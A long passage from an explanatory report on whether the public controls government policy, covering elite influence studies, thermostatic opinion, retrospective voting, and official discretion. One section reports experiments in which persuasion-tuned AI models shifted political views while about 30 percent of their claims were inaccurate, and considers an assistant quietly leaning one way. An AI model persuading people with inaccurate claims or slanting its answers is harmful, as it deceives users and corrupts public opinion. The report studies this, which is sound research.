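| Who really has influence | Estimated slope for the poor | Estimated slope for the affluent |
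|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Only the affluent | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Only the poor | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The estimates are practically identical in all three worlds. Even where the groups differ by more than 10 points, their opinions correlate at about 0.6, so a group with no influence appears to have some of the other group's influence.

The Simpson's paradox argument does not apply directly to Gilens and Page's figure of 0.03, which came from all 1,779 policies. Some coverage confuses their analysis with the one that left out policies without a gap. For example, Strength In Numbers, a podcast that interviewed Enns, described Gilens and Page as having set those policies aside. The two analyses fail for different reasons, and people once found their agreement reassuring.

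### The public as a whole, and an unexplained advantage

Because the income groups are so hard to separate, Enns treated the public as a single group. In a model that also includes business groups and mass-membership groups such as unions, the slope is 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business and 1.11 for the membership groups. These slopes are on a different scale from those of Gilens and Page, and the difference between the public and business is not statistically significant. Enns concludes that policy responds to the general public even when organized interests are taken into account.

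The evidence that policy follows public opinion is weaker than it sounds. The public's opinion has a correlation of 0.95 with that of the affluent, the richest tenth, so the adoption of proposals would rise steeply with public support even if the government listened only to the affluent. The model can be used to separate the public's influence from that of interest groups, but not from that of the affluent. The data also include only one observation of each proposal, so the link between public support and adoption is still only a correlation.

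Policies that the affluent favour more than the poor do also start with a better chance of adoption. In Enns's corrected model, if half of affluent people support a policy, its chance of adoption is about 24 percent when the poor like it more than the affluent do and about 38 percent when the poor like it less. No one has explained this large difference.

Policies have a better chance of adoption when the affluent support them more than the poor do, but Enns doubts that this is an advantage for the affluent. One such policy was a $700 million cut in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. In 1986, 17 percent of the affluent supported the cut, compared with 6 percent of the poor, but the great majority of affluent people opposed it. Enns also finds it absurd to suppose that politicians ignore how popular a policy is and instead track the difference between two groups'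 opinions, which they rarely know.

The statistician Andrew Gelman questioned Enns's argument in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”?* (Gelman, 2026). He accepted the point about method but asked whether the political conclusion changes much. He thought most people had already taken Gilens to mean roughly that policies the affluent prefer are more likely to be adopted, and that readers had always understood claims such as "politicians listen to rich people, not you" as relative. Enns answered that many journalists had taken the claim of zero influence literally, and that this matters because people who believe it have no reason to take part in politics.

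Enns and Gelman are partly talking about different things. Enns has shown that the data do not support a slope of zero for the poor or the middle class. Gelman is asking who tends to win, which depends on the intercept as well as the slope. The Medicare example does not settle the matter, because a policy that most affluent people dislike may still have powerful supporters. If the very rich differ from average citizens in the same direction as the affluent, but by more, then when the affluent like a policy more than the poor do, the very rich probably like it even more. The unexplained advantage could then reflect their influence. Enns mentions the very rich, organized interests and politicians' own views as possible causes, but the first of these cannot be tested with Gilens's data.

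### Who wins when groups disagree

A simpler approach is to count how often each group gets its way when most middle-income people want a change and most affluent people do not, or the reverse. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien did this with Gilens's data in 2017. According to Elkjær and Klitgaard, they found that the two majorities disagreed in only about one case in ten, and that the affluent got their way in 53 percent of those cases and the middle in 47 percent.

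With roughly 180 disputes, the standard error is about 3.7 points, so 53 percent is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The true uncertainty is larger because some questions concern the same decision. Bashir counted at least nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement, each recorded in the data as a separate victory for the affluent.

An even split is also the wrong benchmark, because the government adopted only about a third of all the proposals, which gave an advantage to whichever side opposed change. If middle-income people defended the status quo in 60 of every 100 disputes, and it survived two-thirds of the time regardless of anyone's opinion, they would win about 53 disputes without any influence (40 in which they opposed the change and 13 in which they favoured it). Winning 47 would be slightly worse than that. The 60 is an assumption, but Bashir did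 find that the middle class was more often the side against change. The count therefore rules out an overwhelming advantage for the affluent in open disputes, but not a moderate one.

Elkjær and Klitgaard collected 1,163 estimates from 25 studies, published between 2004 and 2020, of how unequally policy responds to the opinions of different income groups. In about two-thirds of comparisons between rich and poor, policy responded more to the rich, and in 12 percent it responded more to the poor. The rest were ambiguous or roughly equal. The gap between rich and middle-income people was smaller and less common, but it also usually favoured the rich.

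The results depended heavily on how researchers set up their models. In the most extreme result, policy follows the rich and moves against the poor. Elkjær and Klitgaard put the probability of finding this at 0.08 when researchers modelled each income group separately and 0.59 when they put several groups into the same model. Joint models may detect unequal influence that separate models miss. But they also tend to attribute most of the influence to whichever group's opinions are measured most accurately. Better-off people are on average better informed about politics, so their answers may contain less noise, and they could seem to dominate even if everyone had equal influence.

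European studies have reported results much like those from the United States, and sometimes more extreme. Researchers in Germany and the Netherlands closely reproduced Gilens's findings. In Switzerland, a study of referendums found that only the rich appeared to have independent influence. Elkjær and Klitgaard estimate that research outside the United States finds this result in about 7 comparisons out of 10, against 3 out of 10 in American research. This is strange, because most of these countries have stronger unions, higher turnout and less private money in politics. If campaign donations were the main cause of unequal responsiveness, responsiveness should be more unequal in the United States.

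Part of the answer is that studies outside America rely more heavily on joint models. Another part may be that the rich notice changes in circumstances sooner. Elkjær and Torben Iversen found that, in 21 democracies, year-to-year changes in social spending seemed to follow the preferences of the rich, while its long-run level followed those of the middle class. They suggest that better-informed people adjust their demands earlier to what governments are about to do anyway. If so, short-term slopes exaggerate the influence of the rich. A study of Denmark found a pattern that fits this explanation. Unequal influence may still be common to rich democracies, but a shared problem of method would also produce similar results across countries.

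### The very rich and the missing issues

The "economic elite" of Gilens and Page had a household income of about $146,000 in 2012, which is low for an elite. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, can earn enough between them to belong. The people who fund political networks may give away more than $146,000 in a year.

Gilens and Page knew this, and defended their measure as a rough stand-in for the wealthy. In a 2011 survey with 13 policy questions, the opinions of the top 2 percent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent and only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. But the top 2 percent consisted of just 76 people, and people who earn $350,000 are far less wealthy than billionaires.

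Enns used a survey of wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million. Across 66 questions, their opinions had a correlation of 0.67 with those of the general public. Given the correlation of 0.94 between affluent and middle-income people, the correlation between the affluent and the very rich can be no higher than about 0.88, so the affluent must resemble the middle class more than they resemble the very rich. This limit is approximate because the two correlations come from different sets of questions. A correlation of 0.88 would still make the affluent a tolerable stand-in for the very rich, but by the same calculation it could be as low as 0.38. Studying the influence of the very rich would require regular surveys of them, because ordinary national polls include hardly any.

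Opinion data have another gap, which surveying more people would not fill. Researchers can only compare policy with opinion on issues that pollsters ask about, and these are mostly issues already in public debate. Political scientists call control over which issues come up for decision the "second face" of power. A commenter on Gelman's blog suggested that no policy gets onto the agenda unless some faction of the richest 1 percent supports it. Suppose the public wants 100 changes and the rich keep 60 of them from being discussed. If the government then followed public opinion on the other 40, researchers who studied only those 40 would conclude that the government was responsive.

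The problem is less severe in Gilens's data than in voting records, because his list includes many proposals that Congress never took up. When one of them failed, though, Gilens and Page could not tell whether policymakers had considered and rejected it or had refused to consider it. The list also contains few narrow measures, such as a tax break for one or two companies, where one interest group may face no opposition and the public has no opinion to measure.

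The data also can't show where opinions come from. Interest groups and politicians work hard to change people's minds, and Gilens and Page concede that the success of these efforts might help explain why middle-income and affluent people agree so often.

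## Do people notice what institutions do and correct it?

To control a government, people need to see what it does and change their demands in response. A government that does more whenever people want more can still be out of their control if they never find out when it has done enough. Many political scientists doubted that people adjust their demands this way, since few read budgets or follow legislation.

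### The public as a thermostat

The standard account of the return path is the thermostatic model. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that people ask for more of a policy when there is less of it than they want, and ask less insistently as the government supplies it. Soroka and Wlezien, in *Degrees of Democracy*, their book of 2010, treat this as a description of how a working democracy should behave. The model has two equations:

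wish for more = preferred level − actual level

next year's change in policy = γ × this year's wish for more

A negative wish means that people want less. The number γ is the responsiveness of policy.

Suppose spending is 100, people want 120, and each year the government provides half the increase they ask for (γ = 0.5). One public sees what the government spends, while another never learns that spending has changed and keeps asking for 20 more.

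| Year | Spending, informed public | Wish for more | Spending, blind public | Wish for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 110 | 10 | 110 | 20 |
| 3 | 115 | 5 | 120 | 20 |
| 4 | 117.5 | 2.5 | 130 | 20 |
| 5 | 118.75 | 1.25 | 140 | 20 |

Both governments are equally responsive, but only the informed public gets roughly what it wants. The blind public does affect policy, since spending would have risen by only 5 a year if it had wanted 110, but it can't make the increases stop. If people notice only half of any increase, spending settles at 140, which looks like 120 to them.

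Researchers cannot estimate the first equation as it stands. Pollsters rarely ask how much the government should spend on defence, and few people could answer. They ask whether it spends too much, too little or about the right amount. Subtracting the percentage who say "too much" from the percentage who say "too little" gives net support, which stands in for the wish for more. The equations then become:

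net support = a + b × spending + c × influences on the preferred level + error

change in spending = r + g × last year's net support + h × party in power + error

If the public behaves like a thermostat, b is negative. If policy follows opinion, g is positive, though g could also be positive because something else drives both. The preferred level has to be measured by proxy, and for American defence Wlezien used public dislike of the Soviet Union.

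### How strongly people react

Wlezien's data covered 1977 to 1991. A 1 percent rise in the money Congress approved for defence lowered net support for defence spending by 2.7 points, while a 1 percent rise in social spending lowered support for social programmes by only 0.18 points. People seemed to know little about individual programmes. Except for welfare, support for a social programme did not change with that programme's own budget, though it did change with the total budget for all five he studied.

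*Degrees of Democracy* (Soroka and Wlezien, 2004), a working paper that preceded the book, compared the United States, Britain and Canada. Net support for spending fell as spending rose in all six policy areas in the United States and all four in Britain, though the British estimate for roads was shaky. In Canada the reaction was clear only for welfare and the environment. A 4 percent rise in British defence spending cut net support by 15 points. A 3.3 percent rise in American defence spending cut it by 2.1 points, although this figure leaves out effects that build up in later years.

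Soroka and Wlezien had expected this order. Britain was among the most centralised democracies, so one government was responsible for nearly all the spending that people saw. Canadians get services from both federal and provincial governments and have more trouble telling what either is doing. Soroka and Wlezien also separated the general trend in social spending from changes in particular programmes. Canadians reacted to the general trend, but welfare was the only programme whose own budget they seemed to follow. All of these estimates come from short series of 14 to 26 yearly observations.

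Policy follows opinion more closely in the United States than in Britain or Canada, even though Britain had the most alert public of the three. Soroka and Wlezien attribute this closer link to the separation of powers, because Congress can amend what a president proposes, whereas a cabinet usually gets its way in parliament.

*Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link* (Wlezien and Soroka 2012) extended the test to 17 countries, using surveys from 1985, 1990, 1996 and 2006 that asked whether people favoured cuts in government spending. It scored the answers from −100 (everyone strongly favoured cuts) to +100 (everyone strongly opposed them). Each extra percentage point of national income that the government spent lowered the score by about 0.75 points on average, but the reaction depended heavily on how much government revenue states and localities raised for themselves. The example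 countries below come from a later lecture, *The Importance and Variability of Public Responsiveness to Policy* (Soroka 2017).

| Revenue raised by states and localities | Example | Change in support per extra point of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Ireland | −2.33 |
| 13% | France | −1.95 |
| 32% | Norway | −0.17 |

The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Norway is not a federation, so people's confusion seems to come from divided budgets, whether or not the constitution is federal.

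Policy also followed opinion across these countries, but weakly. When support was ten points higher, spending grew 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points faster the next year. The lower estimate, which controls for economic growth and debt, is only marginally significant.

The evidence for this pattern is limited, because the federalism result rests on 31 observations from 13 countries. McGann, Dellepiane‐Avellaneda and Bartle (2022) point out in *Dynamics of public opinion and policy response under proportional and plurality elections* that such studies have at most four observations of opinion per country over 20 years, and usually two, which is too few to show how policy adjusts over time.

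McGann and colleagues instead built yearly series for Britain and the Netherlands from the 1970s to 2015. Both publics reacted to spending, the British about three times as strongly. But when opinion moved one standard deviation to the left, Dutch spending rose by 0.96 percent of national income over four years and British spending by only 0.44 percent. Wlezien and Soroka had expected coalition governments like the Dutch to be slower to respond than single-party ones like the British, and their 17-country estimates had seemed to support this. The question is still open because McGann and colleagues covered only two countries and the 17-country estimates rest on sparse data.

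### What people are reacting to

The public might learn about policy from the news. In an interview, *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (Grossmann 2022), Soroka and Wlezien describe counting sentences about spending increases and cuts in 17 American newspapers and on six television stations since 1980. For defence, welfare and health, coverage tracked what the government did and opinion followed the coverage. This pattern did not hold for education or the environment. In his lecture, Soroka also reported that across 27 countries, people's wish for more welfare spending fell as actual spending rose only where the press was fairly free. He found the same for health and pensions, but found no such pattern when he used general political freedom instead of press freedom.

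Coggins, Stimson and colleagues offer a rival explanation in *Beyond the Thermostat*. They argue that Americans mostly just know which party holds the presidency and infer from that what the government is doing. If a Democrat is in office, people assume that government is growing and start to want less of it. Coggins and colleagues built opinion series for 66 policy areas and measured how far opinion moved away from the president's party each year, on average.

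On 20 of 21 issues that regularly divide the parties, such as taxes and health, opinion moved away from the president's party, typically by about half a point a year. About half of these shifts were statistically significant. On ten issues where the parties differ only occasionally, including education, crime and Social Security, opinion did not move significantly in this way. Support for equal rights for black people, women and gay people mostly rose whoever was in office, which looks like a real change of mind. Importance alone can't explain the exceptions, since few issues have mattered more than civil rights.

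The difference matters for control because people who follow the news can react to what a government does, while people who go by the party label will react to a Democratic president who does nothing and miss a large change that neither party advertises. The evidence cannot fully separate the two explanations, because a change of party usually brings a change of policy. But Coggins and colleagues note that earlier research found thermostatic reactions even when governments weren't acting, which is hard to explain if the public is monitoring spending.

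The reaction may also vary within a country. In *The Public as Thermostat 2.0*, Van Hauwaert and Romero-Vidal studied redistribution in seven West European countries. They found that public opinion responded to policy like a thermostat overall, but that richer and poorer households responded differently.

### Policies that create their own supporters

Political scientists also use the term "policy feedback" for nearly the opposite process, in which a policy creates its own supporters. Paul Pierson set out the idea in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). A new programme gives people benefits worth defending and shapes what they expect from government.

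The best-known case study, Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), describes how Social Security, the American public pension, helped turn older people into the country's most politically active age group. The pension gave them income, time and a shared interest to protect. Richer people usually participate more in politics than poorer people, but on the issue of Social Security, poorer pensioners were more active because they depended on it most. In May 1981, the Reagan administration proposed cutting benefits for early retirees. The outcry was so strong that within days the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against the idea.

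Pensioners had some control here, because they blocked a cut they didn't want. But policy and opinion agree partly because the programme shaped what people want. To the extent that it did, the agreement isn't evidence that the public controls the policy. If Congress had designed a different pension in the 1930s, different beneficiaries might now be defending that one just as fiercely. The programme's influence on opinion needn't be sinister, as people may support a pension because they have seen that it works.

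The thermostatic model can include this process. Suppose people's preferred level drifts toward whatever exists, closing a share m of the gap. The first equation becomes:

wish for more = (1 − m) × (original preferred level − actual level)

If m is 0.8, the government in the earlier example closes a tenth of the original gap each year instead of half. If m is 1, people are content with whatever they have, and policy doesn't change. In both cases the estimated b moves toward zero, as it does when people aren't paying attention. The flat response on Social Security could therefore reflect ignorance, contentment or, as Coggins and colleagues argue, a lack of conflict between the parties.

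### Elections as a corrective

Voters who know little about policy can still remove a government when things go badly. This practice, called retrospective voting, gives leaders a reason to govern well, provided voters judge them on things they can affect.

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters often fail to notice and correct what governments do. In July 1916, shark attacks killed four people in New Jersey at the height of the holiday season. Achen and Bartels estimate that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points that autumn, although presidents have little control over shark attacks. They also studied droughts and floods over the twentieth century and calculated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too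 wet.

In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined whether shark attacks hurt the president's party. They collected every recorded fatal attack in American history and county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found little sign of an effect. The New Jersey effect also shrank when they used other reasonable methods. When they ran the same analysis on elections with no shark attacks, they found apparent effects of that size often enough that the original could easily be chance. The test across all attacks is imperfect, because Achen and Bartels attributed the New Jersey effect to economic damage in resort towns, which a single death elsewhere might not cause. Even so, the New Jersey result is now weak evidence.

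The evidence that voters punish leaders for bad weather is harder to dismiss, but doing so isn't necessarily irrational. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg, 2018) shows that rational voters could behave this way. A flood reveals how well officials had prepared, which voters could not judge in a dry year, so some incumbents lose who would have won without the flood. *Make It Rain?* (John Gasper and Andrew Reeves, 2011) finds that American voters punish presidents for severe weather damage, but react much more strongly to what officials do about it. When a president refuses a governor's request for disaster aid, the president loses votes and the governor gains them.

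Whether voters correct a government depends heavily on what they can see. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that voters reward spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparation prevents about 15 dollars of later damage. A government that responds to those incentives will spend too little on preparation.

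Elections can also fail to correct policy when voters judge performance sensibly. McGann and colleagues found that in Britain, when opinion is neutral, Conservative governments cut spending by about 0.9 percent of national income a year and Labour governments raise it by about 0.6 percent. Opinion has to move two standard deviations to the left before a Conservative government stops cutting. A one-standard-deviation move to the left adds only 1.9 points to Labour's lead over the Conservatives, while a comparable change in views of which party is more competent adds about 6.7. Voters who want higher spending may therefore keep re-electing a government that cuts it, because they don't trust the opposition to run the economy. The correction does come eventually, but it can take more than a decade.

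### When opinion itself is manufactured

We have assumed so far that people form their own preferences about the level of policy. The most serious objection to every measure of responsiveness is that those the public should control may be shaping what it wants.

Suppose that people left to themselves would want spending of 120, while the government wants 90. The government persuades them halfway, so they now want 105, and it provides exactly that. If it closes gaps between policy and opinion as quickly as before, the slope of policy on opinion is unchanged. The public also still acts as a thermostat, objecting whenever spending strays from 105. But if people had originally wanted 140, spending would have been 115, so a 20-point difference in their own wishes would have changed spending by only 10 points. They have lost half their control, though none of these indicators has changed. If the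 government had persuaded them completely, spending would be 90 whatever they had originally wanted.

Persuading people toward a fixed target leaves both equations intact, whereas people getting used to whatever exists at least weakens the measured feedback.

Parents, churches, newspapers and parties shape everyone's opinions, so there is no uninfluenced wish of 120 to compare with, which makes the size of any loss very hard to define. Some influences are still worse than others, depending on whether people hear from rival persuaders, whether what they hear is true, and whether the persuader is also the one they are supposed to be checking.

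The historical record is somewhat reassuring about politicians. Coggins and colleagues found that, on issues that divide the parties, public opinion mostly moves away from the governing party while it is in office. If governing parties usually persuaded the public, opinion would move toward them. But everyone recognises that politicians are trying to persuade them, and opponents answer back. The record contains little about persuasion that people don't recognise as coming from a party.

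AI may make persuasion cheaper and more effective. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. Almost 77,000 people in Britain took part. Most had a short conversation with one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people no AI had tried to persuade.

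A conversation with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Extra training for persuasiveness raised the effect by up to 51 percent, and instructions about how to argue raised it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining every advantage would shift people's views by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start. About 30 percent of the claims in that version were inaccurate, and in general the techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

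A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained, which is a lot for a single conversation of about ten minutes. If someone had such a conversation every month, each one moved them 10 points, and 40 percent of the accumulated effect lasted until the next, they would eventually be about 17 points from their original view just after each conversation and about 7 points from it just before the next. This assumes that effects add up and keep fading at the same rate. The experiments didn't test either assumption.

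Persuading people about candidates seems harder, at least in the United States. Hause Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), had AI models argue for a candidate during three national election campaigns. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier studies had found for campaign advertisements. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, where people had probably heard less about the candidates, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

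Researchers paid these participants to talk to an AI about politics, which few people would do with a campaign's chatbot. Rival campaigns could use their own models to cancel out much of each other's effect. On the other hand, the experiments used models from early 2025 or before, and more than a billion people now use AI systems for other reasons. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a tax proposal may not think of the answer as campaigning, and may never hear the other side. If an assistant used by millions leaned slightly in one direction, pollsters would record the resulting shift in opinion as public opinion, and a government that followed it would score as responsive.

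## How much do officials decide for themselves, and who can overrule them?

Voters and legislators rely on officials to carry out most of their decisions, such as by assessing taxes, inspecting factories and ruling on asylum claims. Officials usually know more about this work than the people who assigned it, and they may want different outcomes. Social scientists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the principals are the people who assign the work and the agents are the officials who do it. Public control over policy therefore depends partly on how much discretion officials have to choose among actions the law permits, and on whether anyone can reverse their choices.

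Bureaucratic drift occurs when an agency uses its discretion to move policy away from what legislators intended. Suppose the House of Representatives wants a farm price support of 40, the Senate wants 50 and the president wants 60, and they pass a law aiming at 50. The agency wants 70. If it sets the support at 60, the president has no reason to sign a law lowering it, so it stands. If the law permits only levels between 45 and 55, the agency has to stop at 55, because a court would strike down anything higher. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, argue that legislators weigh this risk against the drawbacks of detailed laws, which take time to write and waste the agency's expertise.

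We can't tell how well legislators control agencies by counting how often they punish them. Congress rarely cuts an agency's budget or rejects a nominee in protest. The political scientists Barry Weingast and Mark Moran pointed out in the early 1980s that punishment would be rare if Congress had no influence, but also if officials feared Congress so much that they never defied it. Legislators may not even need to monitor agencies themselves, because they can wait for farmers or airlines to complain, and officials who expect complaints may avoid provoking them. Researchers have therefore mostly measured how much discretion officials have, or how they use it.

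### Discretion in the statute book

Epstein and O'Halloran examined 257 major US laws enacted between 1947 and 1992. For each one they calculated r, the share of its main provisions that gave the executive branch authority to decide something. They also counted k, the number of different kinds of constraint in the law, out of a list of 14 that included time limits, spending limits, public hearings and rights of appeal. Their index is:

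discretion = r − r × (k ÷ 14)

If 12 of a law's 40 provisions delegate authority, r is 0.30. If the law also contains 7 of the 14 kinds of constraint, the score is half of r, or 0.15. The Health Research Facilities Amendments of 1965 scored 0.93, the result the formula gives when every provision delegates authority and the law contains only one kind of constraint (13 ÷ 14).

The average score was 0.18. Only nine laws scored above 0.5, and 25 scored zero, most of them on taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage. Scores were about 0.04 lower when the party opposing the president controlled at least one chamber of Congress, which fits the idea that legislators trust agents who share their views. Average discretion was relatively high in the 1960s and fell over the period. The share of provisions that delegated authority stayed roughly constant, but Congress attached more constraints to them.

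Epstein and O'Halloran worked from published summaries of the laws, which can miss a great deal. The Internal Revenue Code of 1954 scored zero on 71 provisions, although it authorised the Treasury to write any regulations needed to enforce it. Clouser McCann and Shipan (2021), in *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, searched the texts of major laws and a database of agencies' regulatory activity, and found that more than 99 percent of major laws from 1947 to 2016 delegated something. The number of agencies that received authority in each law also rose. This suggests that the zeros are wrong, but the low average could still be right, because a law can delegate something without delegating much.

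The index also weights every provision and every kind of constraint equally. A duty to file reports lowers the score as much as a legislative veto, which lets Congress by itself cancel an agency's decision. The Supreme Court ruled legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, yet hundreds remain in statutes, and agencies generally respect them to avoid quarrels with congressional committees.

*Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), by John Huber and Charles Shipan, uses the length of laws to measure how much officials are left to decide. A longer law on a given subject usually contains more instructions, and so leaves them less discretion. The book compares Medicaid laws across American states, and laws from 19 parliamentary democracies. Texas, for example, wrote a comparatively long and specific law on managed care. Ireland passed a precise law against sexual harassment, while Germany's was much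 more open to interpretation. Length is easy to count over long periods, but it is only meaningful when the laws deal with the same subject, and drafting habits and languages differ. A law may also be long because it grants many powers.

A cruder measure compares the number of regulations with the number of laws. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The 2026 Unconstitutionality Index* (2026) counts 2,441 federal rules and 133 laws in 2025, or about 18 rules per law. The institute, which campaigns against regulation, presents the ratio as a sign that agencies have taken over lawmaking. But 2,441 was the lowest number of rules in modern records, and the ratio would double if Congress passed half as many laws, even if officials gained no power. *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws* (Franchino, 2023) finds hardly any consensus on how to measure even the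 constraints that laws place on officials.

### How well agencies are shielded from politicians

Agencies with equally detailed laws can still differ in how easily politicians can lean on them. Selin (2013), in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, recorded 50 features of 321 US federal agencies and bureaus from the laws in force in 2013. Some features limit whom a president can appoint or dismiss, such as fixed terms and rules that allow dismissal only for misconduct. Others limit politicians' power to review what the agency decides, such as having its own income or the right to go to court without the Justice Department. Selin treated each feature as an imperfect sign of an independence that nobody can observe directly:

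feature = intercept + loading × independence + error

The model estimates the loadings and the independence scores together, separately for the two groups of features. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The Federal Reserve Board, whose members serve staggered 14-year terms and which needs no money from Congress, scores 1.87 for the independence of its leadership and 3.82 for the independence of its decisions. The White House drug policy office scores 0.28 and −0.73.

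Many of the loadings reflect which features tend to occur together in agencies, whether or not those features free officials from control. Agencies score as more independent if they have an inspector general or need outside approval for a policy, although both arrangements are forms of oversight. Selin suggests that Congress uses them to keep informed about agencies that are otherwise hard to control. This explanation is plausible, but an agency's score would still rise if Congress gave it an inspector general. The scores also cover only a single year, so they can't show a trend.

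Such scores can differ greatly from practice. For example, the law allowed a president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office", but in March 2025 President Trump fired one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, because her service did not suit his priorities. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could, overturning a 1935 precedent (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The Court made an exception for governors of the Federal Reserve, according to *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026).

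Even before the ruling, the administration had treated such protections as "nonbinding in practice" (Partnership for Public Service, *Dismantling Independence*). The statutes had not changed, so scores based on their text would have shown no loss of independence. Updating the scores to reflect the ruling will produce a sudden drop unrelated to AI.

### When the answer depends on who hears the case

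Officials may use less discretion than the law gives them, or more. A more direct test is whether similar people get different answers from different officials. This is usually hard to measure because officials handle different kinds of cases. Many American immigration courts come close to an experiment because clerks assign asylum cases to judges at random.

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another in the same building granted it to 88 percent. It found similar disparities among the asylum officers who hear many claims first. In one regional office, some officers approved no Chinese applicants and others approved as many as 68 percent. Grant rates also varied with the judge's gender and previous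 job, and with the quality of the applicant's lawyer.

TRAC, a research group that collects court records, reports in *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) that denial rates among judges in San Francisco ranged from 1.3 to 91.6 percent. Chance cannot explain a gap this large. The report includes only judges with at least 100 decisions, and after 100 cases the denial rate of a judge who would deny half of all claims in the long run has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Some of the gap could come from specialised dockets, because their cases are not randomly assigned. The range is also a poor measure for comparing courts or years, because a court with 50 judges is more likely to include an extreme one than a court with five.

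When asylum cases are randomly assigned to judges, the gap between two judges' decisions comes close to Dahl's measure of power. Few of the studies of public opinion offer evidence nearly as strong. But the gap measures the judge's influence over asylum, not the public's.

Managers can reduce these differences. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* reports that the differences shrank somewhat after the courts introduced more training, mentoring and supervision. It also reports that they had grown markedly again by 2016, as the backlog rose and attention shifted to deciding cases quickly. A baseline for variation between officials would have to allow for such changes over time.

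### Appeals and reversals

Courts and tribunals can correct officials' mistakes on appeal, but the rate at which they reverse decisions is an ambiguous measure of control, as congressional sanctions are. A low rate may mean that officials decide well or that reviewers approve whatever reaches them.

The reversal rate also depends on who appeals. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 200 of every 1,000 people who claim a benefit and rightly refuse another 200, all 400 appeal, and the tribunal always gets the answer right. It reverses 50 percent of the refusals it hears and corrects every mistake. Then the government makes appeals harder, and only 60 of the wrongly refused and 20 of the rightly refused appeal. The reversal rate rises to 75 percent, but 140 people are left with the wrong answer. Measuring reversals per 1,000 claims would have revealed the change, since they fell from 200 to 60.

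The share of appeals that succeed can be much higher than the share of all decisions that are overturned. In Britain, claimants of Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for adults, have for years won roughly two-thirds of the appeals that reached a hearing. Yet government statistics show that tribunals have overturned only about one in twenty of all initial decisions. We can't tell how many of the unappealed decisions were wrong without rechecking a random sample of them.

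Reviewers also have discretion. The legal scholar Richard Revesz studied challenges to environmental regulations in a federal appeals court in Washington. He found that Republican appointees voted more often than Democratic ones to overturn regulations when industry had challenged them, and Democratic appointees did so more often when environmental groups had. Judges' decisions have mattered more since June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable, but judges now have to find the best reading themselves. The ruling moved authority from agencies to courts without changing the laws that Epstein and O'Halloran scored, and it will be an obvious reason if courts reverse agencies more often in the coming years.

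### Is discretion a loss of control or a means of it?

A high discretion score might mean that officials have escaped the control of those they serve, but it might also mean that a person can still adapt a rule to an unforeseen case. If AI took over decisions and officials' discretion fell to zero, the change from the baseline would be a gain in control on the first reading and a loss on the second.

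Suppose a rule stops the benefits of anyone who misses an appointment but lets officials excuse people who had a good reason. In each of three offices, 100 people miss an appointment, 20 because they were in hospital. In each of the first two offices, two officials split the cases at random. In the third, a computer program applies the rule without exceptions.

| Office | Excused by official A | Excused by official B | Hospital patients excused |
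|---|---|---|---|
| Officials look at the reason | 20% | 20% | 20 of 20 |
| Officials follow their own temperament | 40% | 0% | about 4 of 20 |
| Program applies the rule | 0% | 0% | 0 of 20 |

The gap between officials shows the problem in the second office, but it is zero in the first and third, so it can't distinguish good judgment from no judgment. The share of people excused is 20 percent in both the first and second offices, so it can't distinguish those two. Only the last column, which records whether outcomes depend on facts that the people who wrote the rule would have cared about, distinguishes all three.

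Discretion is a means of control when decisions depend on the facts of the case, would be much the same whoever made them, and can be corrected by someone who answers to the public. It escapes control when decisions follow the official's own views or interests and nobody can correct them. Most of the indices can't be used to distinguish these two cases. Asylum data come closer because they show differences between judges directly, but they contain much less evidence about whether judges who agree are responding to the right facts.

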